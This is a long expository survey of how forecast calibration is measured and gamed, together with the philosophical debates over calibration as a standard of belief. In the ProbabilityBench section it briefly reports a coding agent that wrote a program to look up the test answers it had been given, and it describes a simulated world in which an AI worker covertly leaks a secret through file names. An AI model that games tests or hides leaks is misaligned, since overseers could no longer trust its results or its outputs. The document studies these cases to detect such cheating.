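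For the 200 answers, the worst case is a user who must accept or reject each one and earns 1/9 for accepting a right answer, 1 for rejecting a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. Accepting and rejecting are equally good when an answer is exactly 90% likely to be right, so she can reasonably accept the 100 answers given at 90% confidence. Only 80 of them are right, so she earns 80/9, or about 8.9, whereas rejecting them all would have earned her 20. The difference of 11.1, spread over 200 answers, gives a CDL of 0.056. A user who accepts answers that are at least 75% likely to be right loses nothing, because in both groups of answers the stated confidence and the actual accuracy are on the same side of her threshold.

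Two forecasters with the same ECE can have very different CDLs. Suppose one always says 50% about an event that happens 55% of the time. His ECE is 0.05, and his CDL is 0.10 because someone who has to bet on one side or the other may choose the wrong one every time. The other spreads his forecasts evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. His ECE is also 0.05, but his CDL is less than 0.003 because any one threshold affects only the few forecasts close to it. Gopalan and Hu show that CDL is always between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

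| Measure | 200 answers | Forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, nudged towards the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.075 | 0.499 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0325 | 0.0005 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.001 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0.056 | about 0.5 |

Like ECE, CDL jumps in the rain example. Suppose someone can choose between a safe payoff of just over a half and a bet on the weather that pays 1 if she wins. When the forecast is 50.1%, she will take the safe payoff, even though she would win every bet.

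CDL also shares ECE's problem with finite samples. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the forecaster who reports true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 has a CDL of at least 1/9 on a finite sample of any size. They also prove that no measure can both limit the losses of every user who takes the forecasts exactly as stated and shrink to zero as the sample from a perfectly calibrated forecaster grows.

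One solution is to compare users only with those who reinterpret the forecasts in a restricted way. In their 2025 paper on decision making, Gopalan and colleagues found that a modest sample is enough for this comparison if the reinterpretation has to preserve the order of the forecasts, but that no finite sample is enough if it only has to be smooth.

Bairaktari and colleagues' *soft-binned calibration decision loss* limits the losses in every task, provided that the user first rounds each forecast to a grid whose spacing depends on the size of the measured error. Leaving aside smaller factors, halving the sampling error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for binned ECE. Rounding seems a reasonable tradeoff, since few people would act differently on 71% and 72%, and users can do it without assuming anything about the forecaster's errors.

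### Four requirements that no measure meets

Gopalan and Hu list four things that one might want from a measure of miscalibration:

1. It should preserve, at least approximately, what makes calibration useful, such as simple decisions.
2. It should be efficient to estimate from a sample of forecasts and outcomes.
3. It should not change much when the forecasts change slightly.
4. It should extend beyond yes-or-no events, to questions with many possible answers or numerical ones.

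By their account, ECE meets only the first requirement, and smooth calibration error meets the first three. They report that no measure meets all four, and doubt that one ever will, since the requirements come from different uses. The soft-binned measure, published the following year, improves on the combination of the first two but still applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

The best measure depends on what you want to know. If you know your users' thresholds, you can calculate their losses directly and don't need a worst case over all tasks. The smooth calibration error is better for judging whether a small adjustment would fix the forecasts. ECE is most useful for comparing systems on the same cases with the same bins, provided the difference between them is well above what chance would produce.

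### Why ranking measures test something else

Papers on the confidence of language models often report a different number, the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A system whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right scores 0.5, and one that always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones scores 1.

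The 200-answer system has an AUROC of 0.594. Correcting its stated confidence from 90% and 60% to 80% and 65% lowers the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Replacing 90% with 2% and 60% with 1% also leaves the AUROC unchanged, but raises the ECE to 0.71. Always stating 72.5% gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so it is closer to a measure of resolution. It is useful if you plan to check the 20 least certain answers, but it doesn't measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

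### Testing against known probabilities

All of these measures compare forecasts with outcomes, because in real data nobody can see the true conditional probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the cases. In each of its three "worlds", hidden factors and a fixed rule determine the outcome, and a short memo reveals only some of the factors. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo gives the exact probability of the outcome for someone who has only the memo.

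In one world, the question is whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter of the alphabet through a file name. The name includes a random 16-letter identifier, and half of the time the worker puts the secret letter in it, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo gives the identifier and a range of m letters that includes the secret one. The letter at that position is certain to be in the range if the worker leaked the secret, and has probability m/26 of being in it otherwise. If the letter is in the range, the probability of a leak is therefore 26/(26 + m), or about 87% for a range of four letters, and if it is outside the range, the probability is zero.

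The other two worlds concern whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts. In each, the outcome depends on eight factors, such as a paper's novelty or a company's cash buffer, and on a random adjustment that isn't in the memo. All the memos also contain irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper.

Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by *KL divergence*, which compares the stated probability q with the true one p\* in each case:

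$$p^*\log\frac{p^*}{q} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}.$$

The penalty is zero only when the stated probability equals the true probability, and it grows quickly as they move apart. If the true probability is 86%, stating 80% gives a penalty of 0.012 and stating 60% gives a penalty of 0.16. The base-rate forecaster scores badly on this measure even though she is perfectly calibrated.

Eight of the 16 models were ordinary language models, and the other eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes and then judged 300 new cases per world, in each of three runs. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. Both cost far more to run than the decision models, which accounted for 10 of the 14 results that no other model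 beat on both price and quality. Perplexity Decider was the cheapest in every world. More expensive models did not consistently give better probabilities. Most of the 16 were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

More examples did not always help. The researchers gave Jev, a decision model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, between 0 and 50 examples. On peer review, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Always stating the base rate would score about 0.36, calculated from the benchmark's published figures, so with 50 examples Luna did worse than a forecaster who ignored the memos. On credit risk, both models improved, Jev more than Luna. On the leaked letter, Jev barely changed, and Luna did best with no examples. One possible explanation is that the examples show what happened but not how likely it was,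 so a model can easily read too much into a few of them.

Known probabilities can also be used to detect cheating. The researchers asked a coding agent to write programs that predict the outcomes, and in some trials gave it the test answers. One program looked up the answers and was right in 100% of the credit cases. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% achievable from the memos. If a company with a 5% chance of default defaulted, the program predicted default, which matched the record but was a bad prediction from the memo.

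Finally, they used the worlds to test a measure of calibration. For peer review and credit risk, they listed about 50 groups, divided the stated probabilities into ten bins, and estimated the multicalibration error as the largest gap for any combination of group and bin, weighted by how common that combination is. The true probabilities have a multicalibration error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size tested, because with about 500 combinations, chance always produces a gap somewhere. The estimates came closer to the correct values as the samples grew, and a forecaster who always stated the base rate still scored much worse than a simple statistical model.

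## Can a forecaster look calibrated without reporting what it believes?

A forecaster judged by calibration error can sometimes lower it by stating probabilities she knows are wrong. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, which *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) restates with three long blocks of days. In the first block, rain is a fair coin toss each day. In the second it never rains, and in the third it always does. The forecaster knows all this in advance.

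Suppose each block lasts 100 days, and 56 of the first 100 turn out wet. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout the first block, 0% throughout the second and 100% throughout the third. She is off by 6 points on a third of her forecasts, so her ECE is 0.02. This error is due to chance, since a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100. Over many repeats of the 300 days, her ECE would average about 0.013.

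A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the first 100 days, and counts 56 wet days and 44 dry ones. He then says 50% on 12 days of the dry block, although he knows it won't rain. He has now said 50% on 112 days, and it rained on 56 of them. He is honest on the other 188 days, so his ECE is exactly zero. If only 44 of the first 100 days had been wet, he would have said 50% on 12 days of the wet block instead. The later blocks are long enough to offset any imbalance in the first 100 days. But anyone who carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 10% will have carried it needlessly on the 12 days he misreported.

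The original version has many three-day blocks, each with one day that has a 50% chance of rain, one that is sure to be dry and one that is sure to be wet, so the forecaster can repair his record as he goes. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster can game the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration in the same way. The problem also arises without this unusual weather pattern. If the outcomes are independent and none is close to certain, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, but some dishonest strategy keeps it down to a power of the logarithm of that number.

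### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events while knowing nothing about them, unlike the strategic forecaster, who understood the weather. This works even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and past forecasts chooses the weather each day.

The forecaster has to randomize. If his method gives a single number each morning, the opponent can predict that number and make it rain whenever it is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Every stated probability will then be wrong by at least 50 points, as Dawid and the statistician David Oakes recognized in the 1980s. But if the forecaster chooses at random between, say, 50% and 70%, the opponent has to choose the weather before knowing which number he will announce.

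Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the result because it "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the first report and publication. His own short proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". If you knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice he rolls, you could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% would cover chances between 65% and 75%, so rounding would add an error of at most 5 points. Over enough days, luck would add no more than about another 5, so your forecasts would be within 10 points of how often it rained.

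The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with finitely many strategies, the forecaster must then have a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected ECE down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points, and a million for an error of one point.

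The minimax proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't provide one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes how to construct one by choosing forecasts so that today's error tends to offset past errors. Suppose it has rained on three more days than expected among the 60% forecasts, and on three fewer among the 70% forecasts. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 60% or 70%.

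| Weather | If he says 60% | If he says 70% | Average change in total imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | excess grows by 0.4 | shortfall shrinks by 0.3 | +0.05 |
| Dry | excess shrinks by 0.6 | shortfall grows by 0.7 | +0.05 |

The average change is the same whatever the weather, and a finer scale of forecasts would make it smaller. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is managing his past record, not predicting anything about tomorrow.

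### What a good record is evidence of

Calibration alone is therefore poor evidence of expertise. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains that many other tests have the same problem. It describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and that someone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. A completely ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same high probability by using a randomized method suited to that test. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among tests he knows.

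Some tests avoid this problem. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed one that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if he can factor large numbers, so passing it may take far more computation than running it. Another approach is to test several forecasters together. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's version checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when another makes a particular forecast. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day may look perfectly calibrated when tested alone, but will fail this test if it nearly always rains on the days when his rival says 90%.

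Real weather is not an opponent, and few forecasters are likely to be using these methods deliberately. Foster and Hart mention the well-calibrated record of FiveThirtyEight, a US forecasting site, where events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time in 107,962 forecasts. They argue that calibration is so easy to achieve for yes-or-no events that we shouldn't be surprised to find it. They don't suggest that the site's forecasters were hedging consciously.

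### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and states r. Her Brier penalty will be (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't, so she expects

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q), which is zero only at r = q. The second derivative is positive, so her expected penalty is lowest there. Her report doesn't affect the q(1 − q) term, and misstating her belief by d adds d² to the expected penalty.

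The strategic forecaster in the three-block example was certain of dry weather on the 12 days when he said 50%, so each of those forecasts received a penalty of 0.25. His Brier score over the 300 days is 0.093, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.083, although his ECE is better. The Brier score penalizes each day separately, so a later forecast can't cancel an earlier penalty. ECE pools all the days with the same forecast, so he can use later days to correct for earlier ones.

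ECE can reward dishonesty even when there is only one forecast. In that case, ECE is the distance between the stated probability, r, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects an ECE of q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. This is linear in r, so unless q is exactly 50%, she minimizes it by stating 0% or 100%. For example, someone who believes there is a 60% chance of rain expects an ECE of 0.48 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%.

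There are many other proper scoring rules. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) points out that every decision made under uncertainty generates one. Someone acts on the forecast, and the forecaster's score is that person's loss. If the user is our umbrella carrier, misreporting a belief can't reduce the expected loss. But a forecaster who believes 50% could say 90% without increasing it, since the user will carry the umbrella either way. The Brier score is *strictly* proper, which means that every misreport makes the expected score worse.

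### Can a calibration measure reward honesty too?

The Brier score rewards honesty, but it doesn't measure calibration. Someone who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but will score 0.25, no matter how many tosses she forecasts. Haghtalab and her co-authors asked whether a measure of calibration could also reward honesty. They call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the process behind the outcomes gets the lowest expected error by always stating the true conditional probability of the next outcome.

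A measure that is always zero is truthful, so truthfulness alone is not enough. A useful measure should also be *complete*, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the record grows, and *sound*, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not.

All three are possible if the forecaster must submit every forecast before seeing any outcomes, and the outcomes are independent. The averaged two-bin calibration error of Hartline and colleagues, for example, achieves this. It squares the total difference between forecasts and outcomes in each bin. If the forecasts are honest, the expected square of each total is the variance of the number of events in that bin. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the sum over all the bins is the same however the forecasts are divided. A dishonest forecaster can change which forecasts share a bin, but this doesn't lower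 the expected error, and any bias in a bin's total raises it.

Suppose the true probabilities of four events are 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%. Each has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If we add up the errors in each bin and square the sum, the expected squares for honest forecasts total 0.96, whether the events are in one bin or split into two pairs. Saying 50% for all four also gives 0.96, so the forecaster gains nothing by hiding the differences, and saying 55% for all four raises the total to 1.00. A more conventional measure divides each square by the number of forecasts in the bin. This gives 0.48 for two pairs but only 0.24 for a single bin, so a forecaster can halve her expected error by saying 50% every time.

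### Why it fails when outcomes arrive one at a time

Hartline and colleagues left open whether a measure could be truthful, complete and sound for sequential forecasting, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Gokul and colleagues have since proved that none can be, even if the outcomes are independent.

The argument starts with calibration measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose rain is a coin toss for ten days and then certain for ten more. About once in a thousand tries, the first ten days will all be dry. An honest forecaster's record then has ten forecasts of 50% with no rain, followed by ten correct forecasts of 100%. If she keeps saying 50% during the wet days, her record has 20 forecasts of 50%, with rain on exactly half the days. With long enough blocks, a complete and sound measure must give the second record the lower error. A forecaster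 who lies only after this rare run of dry days therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

A measure that accounts for the order might penalize late repairs like this one. The general proof covers such measures too, by comparing two ways of generating a record. In both, rain is a coin toss each day. The calibrated version always forecasts 50%, and the miscalibrated version forecasts 50% on dry days and 100% on wet ones. If the record is long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the calibrated version a lower expected error.

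We can turn the calibrated version into the miscalibrated one a day at a time. The expected error has to rise at some step, say when we change day 40. That step only changes the forecast for day 40 from 50% to 100% if the day is wet. So after at least one possible history of the first 39 days, saying 50% on a wet day 40 gives a lower expected error than saying 100%.

We still need to find weather in which this would be a lie. Suppose rain is certain on the earlier days with a 100% forecast in that history, and a coin toss on the earlier days with a 50% forecast. Suppose it is also certain on day 40 and a coin toss every day after that. That history can then occur even if the forecaster has been honest every day so far. If it does, she can lower her expected error by forecasting 50% on day 40, even though she knows it will rain.

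Such a history may be extremely rare, so the proof guarantees only a tiny gain from lying, which shrinks exponentially as the record gets longer. A measure could therefore still be almost truthful. Haghtalab and her co-authors proposed averaging the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the days. A lie that balances the full record will leave many subsets unbalanced. They prove that, under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is always within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

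Gokul and colleagues bring that factor close to 1 with a measure of the form

$$\max(\text{smCE} - \tau,\ 0) + \lambda \times \text{Brier score}.$$

Here τ is an allowance for chance error and λ is a small weight, and both shrink as the record grows. In a long record, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error will almost never exceed τ. Nearly all of her expected error then comes from the Brier score, and no other strategy would give her a lower expected Brier score.

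The allowance can be large for short records. With one of the settings the proof permits, it is 0.24 for 300 forecasts and 0.1 for 10,000. In the three-block example, neither forecaster's calibration error would count, and the honest one would win on her Brier score. But serious miscalibration would also go uncounted, so for a record this short the measure is little more than a Brier score with a penalty for gross miscalibration.

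### If calibration is the goal

Anyone who pays forecasters, ranks language models or trains a system to state its confidence should therefore use a proper scoring rule as the target and calibration error to diagnose what is wrong. Calibration still matters under a proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart show that any proper score can be split, as the Brier score can, into miscalibration and a part that depends on how well the forecasts sort the cases. Better calibration therefore improves a forecaster's score unless she achieves it by sorting the cases so much worse that the loss outweighs the gain.

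The user can also correct miscalibration without asking the forecaster to aim for calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that the user can do this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast so far, the user treats the next 70% forecast as 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least as much as miscalibration had raised it, even if the weather keeps changing.

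A proper score only lets you compare forecasters on the same cases. As Foster and Vohra note, it can't validate a single forecaster unless you already know how unpredictable the events are. The comparison can also depend on the rule. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse under another proper rule. If you know what decisions the forecasts will be used for, you can score them by the resulting losses and add a small Brier term so that lying always worsens the expected score.

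## Is calibration a standard of rational belief?

You can think rain is 70% likely without telling anyone, and without anyone keeping score. Philosophers call this a *degree of belief*, and ask what makes one reasonable. The usual minimum is *coherence*, which means that your degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. They must lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible and 1 for the certain, and for any two statements A and B,

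$$P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) + P(B).$$

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain should think it fair to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, reports the common objection that the money a belief costs you has no bearing on whether it is true. An argument from calibration would avoid this objection, because calibration concerns how beliefs fit the world.

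### Beliefs that could never match the frequencies

Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*, gives such an argument. He distinguishes a reasonable judgment from a vindicated one. Going to see a play can be a reasonable decision, given the reviews, and still lead to a dull evening. He argues that calibration vindicates probability judgments, since they are meant to be a reliable guide to how often things happen. A reasonable judgment may fail, on his view, but one that could not possibly succeed is unreasonable. The betting argument relies on the same principle, with avoiding a loss as the measure of success.

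The remaining premise is about when success is possible. On a single day, an event's frequency is either 0% or 100%, so a forecast in between can't match it. Van Fraassen therefore imagines adding more days, for which the forecaster gives exactly the same probabilities as today. Her beliefs are *potentially calibrated* if, with enough of these days, some possible course of the weather would bring the frequency of every kind of event she has a view about as close as we like to the probability she gives it.

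He proves that beliefs are potentially calibrated if and only if they are coherent. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to rain all day, 30% to dry weather all day, and 60% to one or the other. If 20 days out of 100 are wet throughout and 30 are dry throughout, then "one or the other" is true on 50 days, not 60. Different weather could change the size of each belief's error, but the three errors would still add up to at least 10 points, so at least one belief would be off by more than 3 points however many days we counted. If she had given 50% to "one or the other", all three beliefs would have matched the frequencies in this example.

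Joyce finds the last premise very strong and rather ad hoc. It assumes an unlimited supply of further, logically independent cases that all receive the same probabilities. The extra days can be imaginary, since the argument only needs a possible world in which the numbers match. But then it is hard to see why someone with a question about today should care whether her beliefs fit those imaginary days.

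### Better calibrated but further from the truth

Joyce's more serious objection is that calibration is the wrong measure of success. His example has four statements, two of them true. Suppose the statements are that patients A, B, C and D each have an infection, and only A and B do. A doctor has strong evidence about A and B but none about C and D. She then learns from the laboratory that exactly two of the four are infected, but not which two.

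| Patient | Infected? | Before the news | Sensible revision | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B | yes | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| C | no | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| D | no | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Miscalibration (Murphy's formula) | | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The news makes it likely that C and D are healthy, so she should lower her degree of belief that each is infected. But the only way she can be sure of perfect calibration is to ignore her evidence about A and B and give all four patients 50%. That would improve her calibration but move her beliefs about A and B away from the truth. If calibration were the aim of belief, the doctor should actually believe that A is as likely to be healthy as infected. This is worse than the misreporting in the three-block example, where the forecaster at least knew what he really thought.

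Joyce credits Teddy Seidenfeld, who argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that short-run calibration gives forecasters an incentive to disregard evidence. The frequency in a large group is often easier to predict than the frequency in the smaller group that the evidence points to, so a forecaster can improve her calibration by using the larger group's frequency instead.

Van Fraassen knew that calibration was only part of what we want from a forecaster. He compared it to truth in science, which we also have to balance against informativeness, because bolder theories are more likely to be false. But the comparison doesn't justify the doctor in choosing 50% over the sensible revision. A scientist who adopts a more cautious theory gives up information for a better chance of being right, whereas the doctor would give up information and end up with all four of her beliefs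 further from the truth.

### Measuring closeness to the truth instead

Joyce instead judges each belief by how close it is to the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose someone is 60% sure of rain and 20% sure of no rain. If it rains, the average squared error of the two beliefs is 0.10, and if it stays dry, it is 0.50. If she had been 70% sure of rain and 30% sure of no rain, the errors would have been 0.09 and 0.49. She could have known in advance that the second pair would be more accurate whether or not it rained.

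Joyce proves that for every incoherent set of beliefs, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. He assumes only that the measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions, not that it is squared error. One condition, which calibration error violates, is that moving a single belief closer to the truth, with the others unchanged, always improves accuracy. Another is that if two different sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a closely related theorem for proper scoring rules.

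Not everyone will accept the conditions, but calibration may help us choose a measure of inaccuracy. Suppose you must have the same degree of belief in each of ten statements, seven of which are true. Squared error is lowest if you choose 70%, while plain distance from the truth is lowest if you choose 100%. In *Accuracy and Calibration*, written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew defend strictly proper rules by arguing that a good measure should be lowest at 70%. Matching the frequency is then a test of the measure, and the believer still aims for accuracy.

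### Certain of one's own calibration

Dawid's theorem concerns a coherent forecaster who each day gives the probability of rain tomorrow, knowing everything that has happened so far. You can select days in any way you like, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those after snow, as long as you decide whether to include each day before its weather is known. Dawid proves that if the selection goes on forever, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast on the selected days and the share of them that are wet will shrink to zero.

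The proof treats his errors as winnings in a fair game. If he says 70%, he thinks there is a 70% chance that the outcome will exceed his forecast by 0.3 and a 30% chance that it will fall short by 0.7. His expected error is therefore zero, as it is every day given what he knows at the time. In a fair game with limited stakes, the average winnings per round tend to zero with probability one. But this is *his* probability, so if his beliefs about the weather are badly wrong, his confidence in his calibration is too.

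Dawid thought this was a serious problem. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. He must regard the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum has exceeded his number on 800 of the last 1,000 days, he must still give it a 50% chance of exceeding tomorrow's number, and attribute the record to extraordinary luck.

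The forecaster can't coherently correct himself either. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which he gave a 30% chance of rain. Someone using his forecasts can treat his next 30% as 20%, as in calibeating. But the forecaster already knew his record when he arrived at 30%, so if he changes it to 20%, he has two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them on new evidence, accept *Cromwell's rule*, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. Lasting miscalibration might happen, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own beliefs like a statistical system he has bought, and modify or replace them when they conflict with the record. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better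 forecasts.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane argued that the forecaster's certainty is not unreasonable, since it concerns the infinitely distant future, by which time the forecaster expects to have learned everything that can be learned about the weather. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. Coherence doesn't guarantee good forecasts either, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent.

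The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback, a coherent person may expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose you take a long quiz and don't see the answers. You think it equally likely that you know the subject well and will get 90% right, or that the quiz is full of trick questions and you will get 50% right. Your degree of belief in each answer should be 70%, but you can be almost sure that you won't get close to 70% right. If you saw each result before the next question, you would soon learn which was true and move your degree of belief towards 90% or 50%.

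### Weather that defeats every rule

In 1982 Dawid doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could always stay calibrated, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes showed in 1985 that none could, using the opponent from the previous section who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. Unless the forecaster randomizes, no rule for forecasting from past weather is calibrated on every possible sequence.

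A forecasting rule's failure to be calibrated on one sequence might not matter if it were calibrated on nearly all the others. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) recounts the debate over how common such failures are. Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting rule fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all the rules a computer could follow fail. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every Bayesian forecaster whose method a computer could follow gives them a total probability of zero.

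Belot thinks this reply fails, and he judges the size of a set of weather records in a way that doesn't depend on any forecaster's beliefs. Two players take turns adding blocks of days to a weather record that goes on forever. The first wants a given forecasting rule to end up calibrated, and the second wants it to fail. On her turn, the second player adds a rainy day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, until the average error is more than 25 points either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the rest. The first player can then repair the record for as long as he likes, but she always gets another turn, so the average errors never settle at zero. In topology, a set of records that the second player can always avoid is called *meagre*, and the records outside it are called *typical*, so failure of calibration is typical for every rule.

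In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot calls the resulting attitude arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). A Bayesian must be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical, and no choice of initial beliefs avoids this.

But a sequence can be "typical" in this sense and still be very unlikely. In the same game with coin tosses, the second player could add heads until they made up 90% of the record, then on her next turn add tails until they made up 90%. So in a typical sequence the share of heads never settles down, although a fair coin will almost certainly produce a share that settles at one half. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, including Schervish and Seidenfeld, object that Belot's conditions for modesty would themselves require extreme opinions about how frequencies behave in the long run. They propose that modesty should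 instead mean letting new facts settle disagreements between rival scientific opinions.

The reply weakens Belot's claim that failure is typical, but it doesn't answer Dawid's original worry, because giving failure a probability of zero is strange even if failure is merely possible. A forecaster can coherently doubt his calibration over the next 100 days. If he expects to say 50% every day, he should think there is more than a one in three chance that he will be off by at least 5 percentage points. But he can't treat a long bad record as evidence that his whole way of thinking about the weather is wrong, even though most of us would want him to.

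### Which cases count as alike?

The reference class problem can also lead to incoherence if you use different reference classes for different questions. Van Fraassen imagines someone in Toronto on a cold, overcast December day. He puts the chance of precipitation at one in five, based on the frequency in an almanac. He puts the chance of snow at one in three, based on days that looked like this one. Both frequencies may be correct, but the two estimates are incoherent together, because snow is a kind of precipitation and can't be more likely than precipitation.

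The philosopher Henry Kyburg tried to write rules that would pick the right reference class for any question. Van Fraassen thought this unnecessary. Like John Venn, who set out the frequency view of probability in the nineteenth century, he left the choice partly to the person judging, as long as their probabilities were coherent. Once you have chosen classes for a few basic questions, the rules of probability fix or restrict many of your other answers.

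Calibration doesn't determine how you should sort days into classes. Van Fraassen proves that however you sort them, you will be perfectly calibrated if you announce the correct frequency for each day's class. If you put every day in one class, you will always announce the base rate. If each day were its own class, the only correct frequencies would be 0% and 100%.

The usual way of checking calibration takes as its reference class all statements given the same probability, which may have little else in common. In van Fraassen's example, someone says there is a 1/6 chance of rain today and also a 1/6 chance of no rain. He then gives a 1/6 chance of an ace on each of 1,000 rolls of a fair die. Over the 1,002 statements he will probably be very well calibrated, although his beliefs about rain are absurd.

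This matters most for one-off events. A new rocket's first flight in high wind could be grouped with other first flights, other launches by the same company or other launches in high wind, and the success rate may be different for each group. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any single event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's opinions as a whole. On this view, an engineer's good record is evidence about the engineer. It supports her 70% estimate for this launch only if the launch is similar enough to the cases in her record, which requires another judgment about which cases are alike.

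A much stricter form of calibration leaves less freedom to choose between forecasts. It checks a forecaster on every selection of days that a computer could make in advance, as well as on days with the same forecast. Dawid proved in 1985 that two forecasters who pass all these checks on the same sequence must eventually agree. But the numbers they agree on depend on the information they use, and they are only guaranteed to agree in the long run, not on a single launch.

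### Calibration as reliability

One can defend calibration without claiming that it measures closeness to the truth. Many philosophers think that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight, which mostly produces true beliefs. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), Jeff Dunn argues that for beliefs that come in degrees, reliability means calibration. He argues that, unlike with all-or-nothing beliefs, a process can be reliable without producing degrees of belief that are close to the truth. Someone who is 50% sure of heads before each toss of a fair coin is never close to the truth, yet there is nothing unreliable about how she forms her beliefs. Marc Lange, in *Calibration and the Epistemological Role of Bayesian Conditionalization* (1999), also gives calibration a role in justifying opinions, specifically those revised in the light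 of new evidence.

This partly answers Joyce's objection. Dunn never denied that the doctor's 50% for every patient is further from the truth than her sensible revision. But Dunn's view doesn't explain why she should prefer the revision, and we need accuracy to explain that. It also brings back the reference class problem, because we have to decide which process produced her belief, and a process can be reliable for common infections but unreliable for rare ones.

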